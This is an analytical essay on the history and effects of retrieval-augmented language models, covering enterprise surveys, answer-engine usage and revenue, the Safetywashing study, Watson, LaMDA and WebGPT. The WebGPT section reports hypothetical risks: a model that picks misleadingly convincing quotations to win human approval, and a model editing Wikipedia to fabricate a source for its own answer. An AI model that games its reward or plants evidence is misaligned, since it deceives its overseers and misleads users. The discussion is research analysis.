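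Companies' reports are consistent with this view. *The AI context gap*, an article on a survey of 101 enterprises, says retrieval is already the default way to supply AI agents with a company's own information. Model providers' built-in search tools had overtaken dedicated vector databases. Yet a majority of the companies had seen their agents give confident wrong answers, which they traced to missing or inconsistent information, and most were still building a remedy. The companies had adopted retrieval without first eliminating such mistakes, which suggests either that the mistakes did little harm or that the companies discovered them only after they had started using it.

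The survey is weak evidence about how common retrieval is. With 101 respondents, a share near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the sample is random. The "default source" figure also doesn't measure the share of deployments that use retrieval, because a company may use retrieval for most of its agents and still run many other language-model tools, such as coding assistants or translation, without it.

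Google's figures are larger and even harder to interpret. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, use Gemini Enterprise. The product connects a language model to a company's own systems, so retrieval is probably a large part of what customers do with it, though they can also use it to build agents and automate routine work. Pichai is Google's chief executive and was speaking to investors, and his figure counts a company as a user whether ten employees have the product or all of them do.

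Douwe Kiela, one of the researchers behind the 2020 RAG paper, co-founded Contextual AI in 2023 to build RAG systems for companies. It raised $20 million that year and $80 million in 2024. In 2025 it introduced a model meant to keep answers closer to the retrieved text. The funding shows that some investors expected companies to pay for retrieval, though not how much revenue retrieval brings in. The later model suggests that customers wanted more accuracy than the first systems provided.

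### Users of the answer engines

The best user figures for an answer engine come from disclosures required by the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms and search engines publish their average number of monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported an average of about 185.6 million monthly users for ChatGPT search in the six months to September 2026. Earlier figures appear in Search Engine Land, The Star's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026) and Search Engine Journal.

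| Six months to the end of | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The number of users grew about 4.5-fold in 18 months, although growth slowed to 17% in the last half-year. The preceding figure, 11.2 million, covers a period mostly before ChatGPT search launched. If each person asked the same number of questions throughout, OpenAI would have had to cut the error rate by 78% to keep the number of wrong answers from growing. A fall of that size is possible, since browsing cut o3's error rate on biographies by about as much. But that result compares one model with and without retrieval, and all of these users already had retrieval, so further improvement would have had to come from better models or better search.

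The figures also brought tighter regulation. A service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU can fall under additional rules. After OpenAI reported 159.1 million, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply with those rules.

Google's numbers are much larger, but the company announced them itself. AI Overviews had over 1 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2024, according to Search Engine Journal, and by July 2025 Google put the figure above 2 billion. Pichai said in July 2026 that AI Mode had passed 1 billion.

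Xu and colleagues point out that Google places AI Overviews in its ordinary search results, and that many users may not realise that software wrote them. People therefore don't choose the overviews in the way they choose a chatbot. The 2 billion users show that Google considers the overviews good enough to publish, but not that readers would accept the error rate if they knew it. AI Mode and ChatGPT search are better evidence of demand, since people more often have to open them or ask for a search, but general assistants now also search automatically. Perplexity is private and holds no public earnings calls, so there is no comparable account of its business.

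### Revenue

Revenue is even harder to tie to retrieval. Pichai reported that Google's search revenue grew 17% and its cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter of 2026. Search revenue includes advertising beside ordinary links, and cloud revenue includes computing power that customers rent for any purpose. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and mentions demand for AI infrastructure. These results do not list sales of retrieval systems separately.

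Google's third-quarter results give some indication of what answer engines earn. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) reports that search queries grew at their fastest rate in five years, while search revenue grew more slowly than before, by 12% to $63.35 billion. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that AI Mode queries earned less than traditional searches and that their rapid growth had contributed to the slowdown. He named three other causes, the largest of which was exchange rates.

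Google did not say how much each cause contributed. Search Engine Journal's writer estimates that exchange rates explain one or two of the five points by which growth fell from the second quarter. How much of the rest is due to AI Mode is unknown. The writer has a business interest in the subject, because he or she runs a company that measures how often brands appear in AI answers. The rise in queries is also uncertain, because Google has not said how it counts them in AI Mode. If each turn of a conversation counts as one query, longer conversations would raise the total even if people had no more to look up.

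ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*. But that figure covers all of ChatGPT, including conversations that involve no search.

There is good evidence that use grew, but not of how much that growth was worth in money. The user numbers also do not show that retrieval caused the growth, because over the same years developers released better models and Google showed answers to people who were already searching. The strongest evidence for retrieval's role is that these products depend on it for anything recent.

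### Truthfulness and general capability

A related argument is that making a model more truthful is hard to distinguish from making it more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this for a wide range of AI safety tests. The term means presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety, deliberately or not.

They first gave each model a score for general capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and medicine, and rescaled each benchmark so that none would count for more just because its scores varied more. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its total under those weights:

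```
capability score of model i = (B × PC1)_i
```

*B* is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model, and PC1 is the list of weights. The resulting single score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model of the time, scored 4.85, and a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the order is identical and −100% if it is reversed. If two rankings of five models differ only because the top two have swapped places and so have the bottom two, the correlation is 80%. The researchers repeated the calculation using the amount of computing used to train each model instead of its capability score. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics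 sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. They treat anything below 40% as low.

To measure truthfulness, they used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Scores had a correlation of 81.2% with capability and 83.1% with training compute. The models' ranking on this test matched their capability ranking about as closely as their rankings on the two college mathematics exams matched each other. The correlation was still 69.7% for models without chat training, which might be expected to repeat the misconceptions in their training text however capable they were.

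On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the answer the user prefers, however, scores had a correlation of −66.8% with capability, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the result depended on the formula. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of 20.1%.

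The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy. Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to each answer and is right 60% of the time, while another assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score adds a term that, in this simple case, is the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong. The first model therefore scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. A developer using the Brier score could report better "calibration" after making a model more accurate, even if the model's confidence had become no better at indicating when it was likely to be wrong.

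### What the correlation means for retrieval

Ren and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat a higher TruthfulQA score as proof of special work on safety, because a developer could expect much of that rise just from training a larger model. But if a more capable model repeats fewer misconceptions, its users still get fewer false answers. A correlation between rankings doesn't mean that capability accounts for 81% of a model's truthfulness, and two equally capable models can still differ in truthfulness.

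*Safetywashing* also compared different models, whereas the case for retrieval depends on comparing the same model with and without documents. Ren and colleagues discuss holding the model constant as a way to keep capability from distorting a safety measure, but they doubt that researchers will keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. OpenAI held the model constant in its browsing tests, so a correlation across models cannot explain the results. The models in *Safetywashing* are from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern may have changed since.

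Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that will persist as models grow than on properties that improve with scale. Some of what retrieval fixes does seem to improve anyway, since gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it. Better models still lack recent or private information, but supplying it makes them useful for more work, which is an improvement in capability by almost any definition. Knowing when to decline to answer is closer to what Ren and colleagues would count as a separate safety property, and retrieval sometimes made models worse at it. Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given documents.

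This supports the view that retrieval mainly widened deployment, but it doesn't make the original research safetywashing. Lewis and Perez openly presented their method as a way to perform better on tasks that require knowledge. The accusation has more force against work that researchers justified by its safety benefits, and critics of WebGPT, OpenAI's early browsing model, argued that it sped up AI development.

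### What people would have used instead

The main reply is that wider deployment is a benefit if the answers are better than what people used before. The jump from zero to 80 wrong answers includes only the chatbot's mistakes. Before the shop had a chatbot, customers read the returns page themselves, and some misread it. If 12% did, the chatbot reduces misinformed customers from 120 to 80 per thousand. If only 3% did, it raises the number from 30 to 80. The chatbot's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing the chatbot can't establish which case applies.

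The comparison is more complicated when an easy source of answers leads people to ask questions they would not otherwise have looked up. Google says that most AI Mode queries are additional to the searches people would have made, though nobody outside the company can check this. For these questions, the alternative to the chatbot's answer is no answer. Of 2,000 extra customers who ask about refunds, 1,840 learn the rule and 160 form a false belief. At the earlier values that is still a gain, but it would be a loss if each mistake counted for 12 instead of 9.

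To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign people with real questions to either an answer engine or whatever they would otherwise have used. They would have to test what people in each group, including those who gave up, believed or did afterwards, and weigh each mistake by its consequences. They would also have to record how many questions people asked and how long they took, since saving time is a large part of what the products offer.

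Existing experiments measure only some of this. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. That counts against the idea that the overviews are an obvious improvement for readers. But readers can be satisfied with a false answer, so the experiment does not show which group ended up better informed. The lost clicks also reduce publishers' income, since at least half of the pages that overviews cite carry display advertising. If fewer publishers can afford to write, answer engines will have less to retrieve.

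The headphone shop could run its own version of the experiment cheaply. It could show the chatbot to a random half of its visitors for a few months, then compare how many customers in each half sent back opened headphones after the deadline.

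## The view that the products would have come anyway

A skeptic can accept that retrieval made chatbots more accurate and useful but doubt that research on hallucination had much to do with it. Question-answering software had looked things up in documents for decades. Companies with search engines had commercial reasons to connect a language model to them as soon as one wrote well enough, and customer complaints would have pushed them to deal with false answers. On this view, much the same products would have launched at about the same time without the papers of 2020 and 2021.

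The plausibility of this view depends on which research one supposes never happened. If the RAG paper alone were missing, another group could have published something similar. If nobody had studied retrieval at all, companies would have had far less to build on. Skeptics usually mean a case in between, in which researchers keep working on search and question answering but nobody studies retrieval as a remedy for invented facts.

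### Systems that answered from documents before 2020

*What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation, aka RAG?* (Merritt, 2023), an article for the chip maker Nvidia, traces the technique to the early 1970s, when researchers built programs that answered questions from text on narrow subjects such as baseball. In 2002 Microsoft researchers described AskMSR, which took answers from search-engine results and relied on the right answer appearing on many pages.

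IBM's Watson is the closest precedent for the enterprise chatbot. Twelve years before ChatGPT, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explained in *Building Watson* that IBM wanted a challenge that would be as famous as its chess computer, Deep Blue, and also matter to its business. They argued that keyword search served companies badly, and that software should answer questions using a company's documents and justify its answers. They listed health care, compliance and customer support among its uses.

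They chose the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as the demonstration. Watson searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, with no access to the web during play. For each clue, it ran several kinds of search and extracted several hundred possible answers. The team aimed to have the right answer among the top 250 for about 85% of clues. Other programs then gathered and scored evidence for and against each candidate, and a statistical model combined the scores into a confidence level.

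Watson answered only when its confidence was high enough, because the show deducts money for a wrong answer. To show why this helps, Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a system that can answer 40% of all clues correctly. If its confidence scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, it could attempt only half the clues and get 80% of those right. IBM had built a retrieval system that could decline to answer ten years before Lewis and Perez published a design that could not.

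Watson beat two human Jeopardy! champions in January 2011, a month before the broadcast, according to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project. Building it had taken about 20 researchers more than three years. An older IBM system, which a team of four had developed over six years, got only 13% of the clues right after a few weeks of adaptation. Watson also gave short answers, not paragraphs. By 2010 IBM had begun adapting its software to medicine and enterprise search, so it had the commercial motive, but it had no easy, general way to write an answer.

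Google put direct answers in front of far more people in January 2014, when it introduced featured snippets, boxes that show a short piece of a website in answer to a question, often at the top of the search results. Search Engine Land's *Google publishes comprehensive guide to featured snippets* reports that the company considered them important for mobile search and voice assistants, where a list of links is awkward to use. When a Google speaker reads a snippet aloud, it names the source page, and the accompanying app provides a link. Some people feared that publishers would lose visitors, but Google, which had an interest in defending snippets, says they brought publishers visitors.

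Google also had a way to bring its research into its search engine. *Introducing Structured Snippets, now a part of Google Web Search* (Cortes, Harb and colleagues, 2014) announced a feature from Google Research that extracted facts from web pages, such as a camera's sensor resolution, and added them to the search results.

DrQA followed in April 2017. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) wanted software that could find the right article among five million and locate the answer in it. They chose Wikipedia because it was more complete than the databases question-answering systems often used, and noted that their method would work on other collections, even a newspaper updated daily. They also proposed training the search and reading parts together, which REALM and RAG did three years later. Danqi Chen later co-wrote the Dense Passage Retrieval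 paper, and her DrQA co-author Jason Weston co-wrote the 2021 study that found less hallucination with retrieval. This continuity is good evidence that RAG grew out of ordinary work on question answering.

None of these projects aimed to stop a language model from inventing facts, but this supports the skeptic less than it seems to, because none of them used a model that wrote its own sentences. Featured snippets and DrQA copied text from a page, and Watson chose among extracted candidate answers. All three could give a wrong answer, but invented facts became a serious problem only when developers let a model write the text.

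### Facebook and Google before ChatGPT

Two later projects did use models that composed text, and both connected them to a search service. Komeili, Shuster and Weston published Facebook's version in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* in July 2021, several months before OpenAI's WebGPT. They said they added search because language models hallucinate and their knowledge stops at the date of training. One model turned the conversation into a search query, Microsoft's Bing returned pages, and a Fusion-in-Decoder model used them to write a reply. For training, the researchers collected 9,633 conversations in which one of the two people could search the web.

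They also tried DPR on an index of 109 million web pages, but the model predicted human replies slightly better with Bing, as measured by perplexity. They added that a private index is hard to keep current and lacks the ranking methods that search companies had refined over decades. Fourteen months after the RAG paper, researchers at the same company preferred a commercial search engine to their own index. That fits the skeptic's claim that search companies already held the most valuable part.

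Crowdworkers then chatted with the system and with a version that had no search, and marked each reply as they went.

| Share of replies marked as | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% |
| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% |

Errors fell from about 54 replies to 40, out of roughly 760 for each system, a difference that could be due to chance. The rates are also suspiciously low. Both versions used BART-large, which had made false statements in 68.2% of its replies in Shuster and colleagues' study of the same year. The topics and training differed, but people probably miss many errors while chatting. The gain in engagement is much clearer, and it reverses the earlier finding that retrieval made chatbots duller. A company could have added search just to make its chatbot more engaging.

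Google's version was LaMDA, a family of conversational models with up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described it in *LaMDA* in January 2022. The model drafted a reply, then sent queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and revised the draft using the results. In one conversation, the model drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although her first solo exhibitions came after his active years. After two searches found no support, it replaced the claim with a linked statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

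Google scored this ability separately from safety, which covered matters such as harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, groundedness is the share whose claims an authoritative source can support. Informativeness is the share of all replies that make such supported claims. If 60 of 100 replies make claims about the outside world and sources support the claims in 45 of those replies, groundedness is 75% and informativeness is 45%. A chatbot could raise its groundedness by making only a few safe claims, but its informativeness would fall.

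LaMDA reached a groundedness of 73.2%, so more than a quarter of its factual replies lacked support. It gave a link in 65% of the cases that needed one. Thoppilan and colleagues said they wanted to keep the model from making plausible statements that contradict established sources, and to let users judge a reply by the reliability of its source. They also mentioned facts that change over time, such as a tennis player's age.

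These two projects make it unlikely that everything depended on the RAG paper, but they are not equally independent of it. Facebook's system reused DPR and Fusion-in-Decoder and had two authors in common with the hallucination study. LaMDA came from another company and used search as an outside tool instead of training its own retriever, though Thoppilan and colleagues cited RAG, REALM and Facebook's system as related work. Both teams named false statements as a reason for adding search. The skeptic can use the two projects to show that no single paper was necessary, but not that companies would have built the same systems without any concern about hallucination.

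### Whether retrieval or the generator was missing

Thirty months passed between the RAG paper in May 2020 and the release of ChatGPT. Perplexity launched within weeks of ChatGPT, and Bing Chat followed in February 2023. This timing suggests that companies were waiting for something other than retrieval, since products would otherwise probably have spread soon after researchers released the code.

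Older experiments point to the part that produces the answer. Chen and colleagues measured how DrQA's score on SQuAD changed with the text its reader received.

| Text given to DrQA's reader | Exact match |
|---|---|
| The paragraph that contains the answer | 69.5% |
| The whole article that contains it | 49.4% |
| Five articles found by search | 27.1% |

The five articles contained the answer for 77.8% of the questions. If the reader had done as well with them as with the right paragraph, it would have scored about 54%. Failed searches therefore account for roughly 15 of the 42 points that DrQA lost. Some of the remaining loss came from the questions, which could be ambiguous without the paragraph people had in front of them when they wrote them. But the score fell by 20 points even when the reader received the right article, so better search alone would not have fixed the system.

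Facebook's chatbot had a similar weakness four years later. Komeili and colleagues measured how many words each reply shared with the sentences the human speaker had relied on at that point.

| Text given to the generator | Overlap with those sentences |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 6.8 |
| Pages from the system's own Bing search | 6.9 |
| Pages from the human speaker's search | 7.5 |
| The sentences the human speaker had selected | 23.1 |

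Supplying better pages hardly changed the score, but supplying the exact sentences more than tripled it. The measure understates the value of search, since a reply can draw on other sentences and still be good. However, the researchers' examples show the same problem. The system named the wrong musician on a song although the pages held the correct information, and in other cases it wrote something more generic instead of using correct information.

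However, RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder had already used retrieved text well in 2020, after being trained for the specific task. The missing part was probably a general model that could work from unfamiliar documents without such training and write a full answer on request. Results from 2023 support this, as LLaMA answered many more questions correctly when researchers simply put passages in its prompt.

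A rough model shows why the order of events matters. Let *R* be the date when retrieval was ready, *G* the date when a good enough generator was ready, and *B* the time needed to build a product from them:

```
launch date = later of (R, G) + B
```

With *R* in May 2020 and *G* in November 2022, a two-year delay to retrieval would not have moved the launch, and a three-year delay would have moved it by six months. This supports the skeptic if the research did not also shorten *B*. However, public code and engineers who already knew the method may well have shortened *B*.

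The date for *G* is also debatable. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, and customers could have put passages in its prompt. ChatGPT may have mattered partly because it showed that a huge audience wanted to ask a chatbot questions. Google had LaMDA, a large conversational model with search, by January 2022 but did not begin testing generated answers in its search engine until May 2023, three months after Bing Chat appeared. Google may have needed pressure from a competitor. It may also have thought that LaMDA gave too many unsupported replies to be released, in which case hallucination helped set the timing.

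### What participants say

Patrick Lewis, the RAG paper's lead author, told Merritt that a paper by Google researchers had inspired his team, which wanted to pack more knowledge into a model's parameters. They imagined a trained system with "a retrieval index in the middle of it". When Lewis added a promising retriever from another team at the company, the first results were so good that his supervisor told him to "take the win". Lewis also said they would have thought harder about the name if they had known how widely the work would spread.

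This account makes RAG sound like a timely combination of existing parts that another group could have found soon afterwards. It also suggests that the team had not planned a commercial product. Both Lewis and Nvidia had a commercial interest in RAG. By 2023 Lewis led a RAG team at Cohere, which builds language models, and Nvidia sells chips and software for RAG. Those interests would give them a reason to exaggerate the paper's importance, but they do not explain why Lewis gave so much credit to others, so that part of his account is more believable.

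His co-author Douwe Kiela followed a more direct path from the paper to products. He founded Contextual AI, then joined Google DeepMind in May 2026 with more than 20 of his company's researchers under a licensing agreement. Google evidently valued their expertise, but the deal came six years after the paper, so it is weak evidence about whether answer engines would have launched without the paper.

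Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, also came from research. He had a doctorate in computer science and had worked at OpenAI, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 265*. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*, he says that Perplexity backs every answer with sources, much as an academic does in a paper. He was promoting his product, and the comparison doesn't show which research, if any, led him to the design.

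He has also described a demo that the founders built on Twitter data, which they collected using fake academic accounts and AI-written research proposals, according to 404 Media's *Perplexity's Origin Story*. The company took off after that demo. If his account is right, access to data that was hard to search elsewhere contributed at least as much to Perplexity's early growth as any promise of truthful answers.

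### Open code, shared tests and the habit of citing

A critic of the skeptic can reply that the products drew on the research more than its timing suggests. Researchers gave away code, test questions and trained models, so a start-up did not need a team like IBM's 20 specialists. Lewis and three co-authors wrote that developers could use their method with as few as five lines of code. Komeili and colleagues built on a public version of DPR and released their own models and conversations. Google tested LaMDA's groundedness on 784 turns from conversations that Emily Dinan and colleagues had published.

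This is strong evidence that the research sped up further research. Its effect on products is harder to establish, because most of them dropped joint training, and a developer who put search results in a prompt did not need the RAG code. Embedding search is a better example of a lasting contribution, since many enterprise chatbots still depend on it. But it came from work on search, which the skeptic assumes would still have happened. FAISS, the Facebook library that stored the RAG paper's embeddings, was older than the paper.

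The practice of citing sources also has several origins. TREC, a series of question-answering competitions run by a US government agency, required systems to justify their answers with documents from a fixed collection. IBM wanted to give its business customers answers with justifications, and in 2014 Google linked its snippets to the pages they came from. The RAG paper described tracing an answer to its source as an open problem, but its model did not add citations to its output.

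Citing sources is still harder for generated text than for a snippet. A snippet comes from one page, so the right link is obvious, but a generated paragraph may combine several pages with knowledge from the model's weights. LaMDA's developers had crowdworkers rewrite replies and attach web addresses, then trained the model to do the same. Such research could have shaped how answer engines cite sources, even if the wish to cite them was much older.

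### Three alternative histories

Retrieval-based products would very likely have appeared anyway. IBM had planned for business customers by 2010, Google was answering questions above its links by 2014, and Facebook and Google had both connected conversational models to search by early 2022. This evidence is strongest for large companies that owned a search engine or could pay for access to one. It does not show that the products would have appeared without any retrieval research, because IBM's Watson team had spent years on TREC and had received government funding for its earlier system.

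It is more plausible that the products would have arrived later without the papers, though probably by months rather than years. This is a judgement from the order of events. The thirty months before ChatGPT's release gave others time to develop the same method, and Google was already doing so with LaMDA. Perplexity launched within weeks of ChatGPT, which suggests that its founders were ready to build, but they might have needed longer without published examples. Enterprise chatbots might have been delayed more than answer engines, because they could not use an existing web search engine and relied more on embedding search.

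The hardest alternative to rule out is that the products would have launched without citations. ChatGPT reached a huge audience without showing any sources, so users did not insist on them. Google would probably have kept its links anyway, because it already used them for snippets and needed publishers to keep supplying pages. Perplexity made sources part of its identity by following academic citation practice, which long predates language models. These reasons apply less directly to a general chatbot or a company's internal assistant, and a developer could easily have shipped the answer alone. Records of why designers at OpenAI and Microsoft added links in 2023 would be better evidence than any of these precedents.

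## WebGPT and the dispute over giving models the web

Most early research on retrieval aimed to improve question answering. OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited the pages it used, also had roots in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *WebGPT* (December 2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues thank two alignment researchers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, for suggesting the project. They also thank Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy in language models.

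The paper's introduction gives a more ordinary reason for the work. Systems that write paragraph-length answers could become one of the main ways people learn about the world, but at the time they did worse than people.

### How the model used a browser

REALM and RAG had tried to improve the search. Nakano and colleagues left the searching to Microsoft's Bing and trained GPT-3 to use it. At each step, the model received a text summary with the question, the visible part of the current page and some other information, and had to respond with one of a few commands.

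| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens that page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next occurrence of a phrase |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| Quote | Saves an extract as a reference, with the page's title and domain |
| End | Stops browsing, either to write an answer or to skip a nonsensical or controversial question |

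For the headphone shop's customer, the model could search for the shop's returns policy, open the page, jump to the word "opened", quote the 14-day rule and stop. At each step, it had no memory of earlier steps beyond what the summary recorded. Browsing also ended when the model reached a limit on the number of actions (100 in the main tests) or on the total length of the quotations. If the model had saved at least one quotation, it then received the question and the quotations and wrote its answer.

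### Training on human judgements

GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without training, so people had to demonstrate them. Contractors used a graphical version of the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, 92% of them from ELI5, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate their demonstrations.

A model trained only to imitate people is unlikely to do much better than they do. The researchers therefore collected about 21,500 comparisons, in each of which a person read two model-written answers to the same question, with their references, and said which was better. They used about 16,000 of these to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

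```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))
```

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%.

Nakano and colleagues used these scores for best-of-*n* selection, in which the model researches and answers the same question *n* times and the software keeps the highest-scoring answer. This takes more computing for each question, without changing the model's weights. They also used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. A model trained hard against a reward model tends to exploit the reward model's errors, so the researchers also penalised the model for moving too far from the imitation-trained version.

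The best WebGPT system used a 175-billion-parameter model trained by imitation to generate 64 answers, then kept the one that scored highest. It did not use reinforcement learning, which added little when combined with this selection.

### What the tests measured

| Comparison on ELI5 questions | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best of 64 against the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |
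| Best of 64 against a single answer from the same model | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning against imitation alone | 58% |

For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations and hired new judges with minimal instructions. They put more weight on the comparison with the demonstrators, because both sets of answers had references that judges could check and many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers. Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, which suggests that WebGPT learned something from training on human preferences that it had not learned from imitation.

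Selection improved the answers from OpenAI's existing model much more than doubling its parameters would have. By the formula above, a 68% preference corresponds to about 0.75 points, while doubling the parameters added only about 0.09. If that rather noisy trend continued, matching the gain from selection would take about eight doublings, or roughly 300 times as many parameters.

However, people may prefer a false answer. The judges considered accuracy, coherence and usefulness, but the training used only their overall judgment. The researchers also did not measure hallucination on ELI5 directly, because judges had trouble spotting subtle cases. They based their belief that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 on an earlier study of chatbots by Shuster and colleagues, and on the finding that WebGPT was about as accurate as its demonstrators. WebGPT therefore added little direct evidence that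 retrieval reduces hallucination, even though truthfulness was one of the project's main aims.

The WebGPT paper has better evidence on common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit them, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. The test counts "I have no comment" as true, and GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when prompted to be helpful. WebGPT almost always attempted an answer, and its answers were still true more often than GPT-3's. The share of its answers that were both true and informative also rose with model size, whereas GPT-3's did not.

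The comparison is slightly uneven because people graded WebGPT, while an automated scorer graded GPT-3. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which accidentally left about 3% of them empty, and empty answers counted as true. That could account for a few points at most.

A quarter of WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA questions were still false, and some of the false answers cited sources. When asked whether something you dream of doing will happen if you wish for it, WebGPT replied that the power of thought could make it happen. Nakano and colleagues report that it sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages when answering such trick questions. They suggest this happened because the questions were too different from the ELI5 questions used in training.

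### Risks the paper named

References made the judges' job easier because checking whether a quotation supports a claim is simpler than establishing whether the claim is true, and judges are more likely to agree. But Nakano and colleagues warn that judging answers this way rewards a model for choosing quotations that judges will find convincing, even when they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. They mention debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides of a claim, as a possible remedy. They also worry that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely on them too much.

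WebGPT had access to the live web both in training and in use. The researchers pointed out that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behaviour once the model happened to try it. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low, because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and was far from capable of getting around those limits. They added that the burden of proving safety should rise as models improve, even for web access during training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch harmful behaviour early.

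### Hilton's case for truthful models

Jacob Hilton, who led the project, set out his reasons soon afterwards in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Hilton proposed building useful language models that are competitive with the best systems of their day and rarely state "negligent falsehoods", Evans and colleagues' term for avoidable errors.

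A negligent falsehood is a small, fairly unambiguous alignment failure because the model could have avoided the mistake and so failed to do what people wanted, whereas a model that gets a fact wrong because it has never encountered it lacks a capability. Hilton hoped that working on such alignment failures would teach researchers how to train models on human feedback, use AI to help people supervise AI, and make failures very rare. He later told the science writer Chris Patrick, for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, that most of WebGPT's benefit was practice.

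He also suggested a target for the next few years. In ordinary use, 99.9% of the claims a model makes without hedging would be free of negligent falsehoods, and 90% of AI researchers would be unable to get one from it in ten messages. Nobody seems to have measured a product against this target. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims in everyday ChatGPT use were wrong, but that figure includes errors the model could not have avoided. The model would meet the first half of Hilton's target only if no more than about one in 45 of those errors were negligent.

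A commenter worried that researchers would get honest answers to 98% of questions and treat alignment as 98% solved, even though the remaining 2% contained the hard part. Hilton agreed that people might misread the results this way.

The post also replies to three objections that bear on the wider dispute.

The first is the worry, which he called "AI unboxing", that research like WebGPT encourages people to let models act in the outside world. Hilton took this seriously but thought the case for it weak. He argued that more capable models need less access to do harm, so only severe restrictions would improve safety much, and those would greatly hinder research. He preferred to discover risky behaviour while little was at stake and to let organisations gain experience handling it. But he thought researchers should pause before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects.

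A critic could also say that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Hilton conceded that this was more likely for WebGPT than for narrower alignment projects. But he doubted that a purely commercial version would have relied nearly as much on human feedback, and he thought people outside the alignment community were unlikely to take up work on negligent falsehoods in particular "in the near future".

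Hilton's thinnest reply was to the objection that truthful models are worth more, so the research could attract investment in larger and more dangerous ones. He referred to an earlier argument that this was not a major concern and recommended care over what to publish and deploy. Careful publication can slow down imitators, but a better product is still worth more to the company that owns it.

### Whether others took up the same problem

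Whether Hilton's forecast was right depends on how narrowly one reads it. Facebook and Google were already concerned about false statements in general, as their search-based chatbots show. Google's LaMDA also weakens his point about human feedback, since its training relied on replies that crowdworkers had rewritten. These rewrites resemble WebGPT's demonstrations more than its comparisons, but they show that a company could invest in human guidance without the motive behind WebGPT.

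The narrower idea, that a system should avoid errors it has grounds to expect, took longer to spread. In 2024 Joren and colleagues presented a method for withholding risky answers, and in 2025 Kalai and colleagues proposed penalising wrong answers. Both address much the same problem as Hilton without using his term. This work came more than two years after his post, so the forecast probably held for the near future, though companies did not ignore the problem for long.

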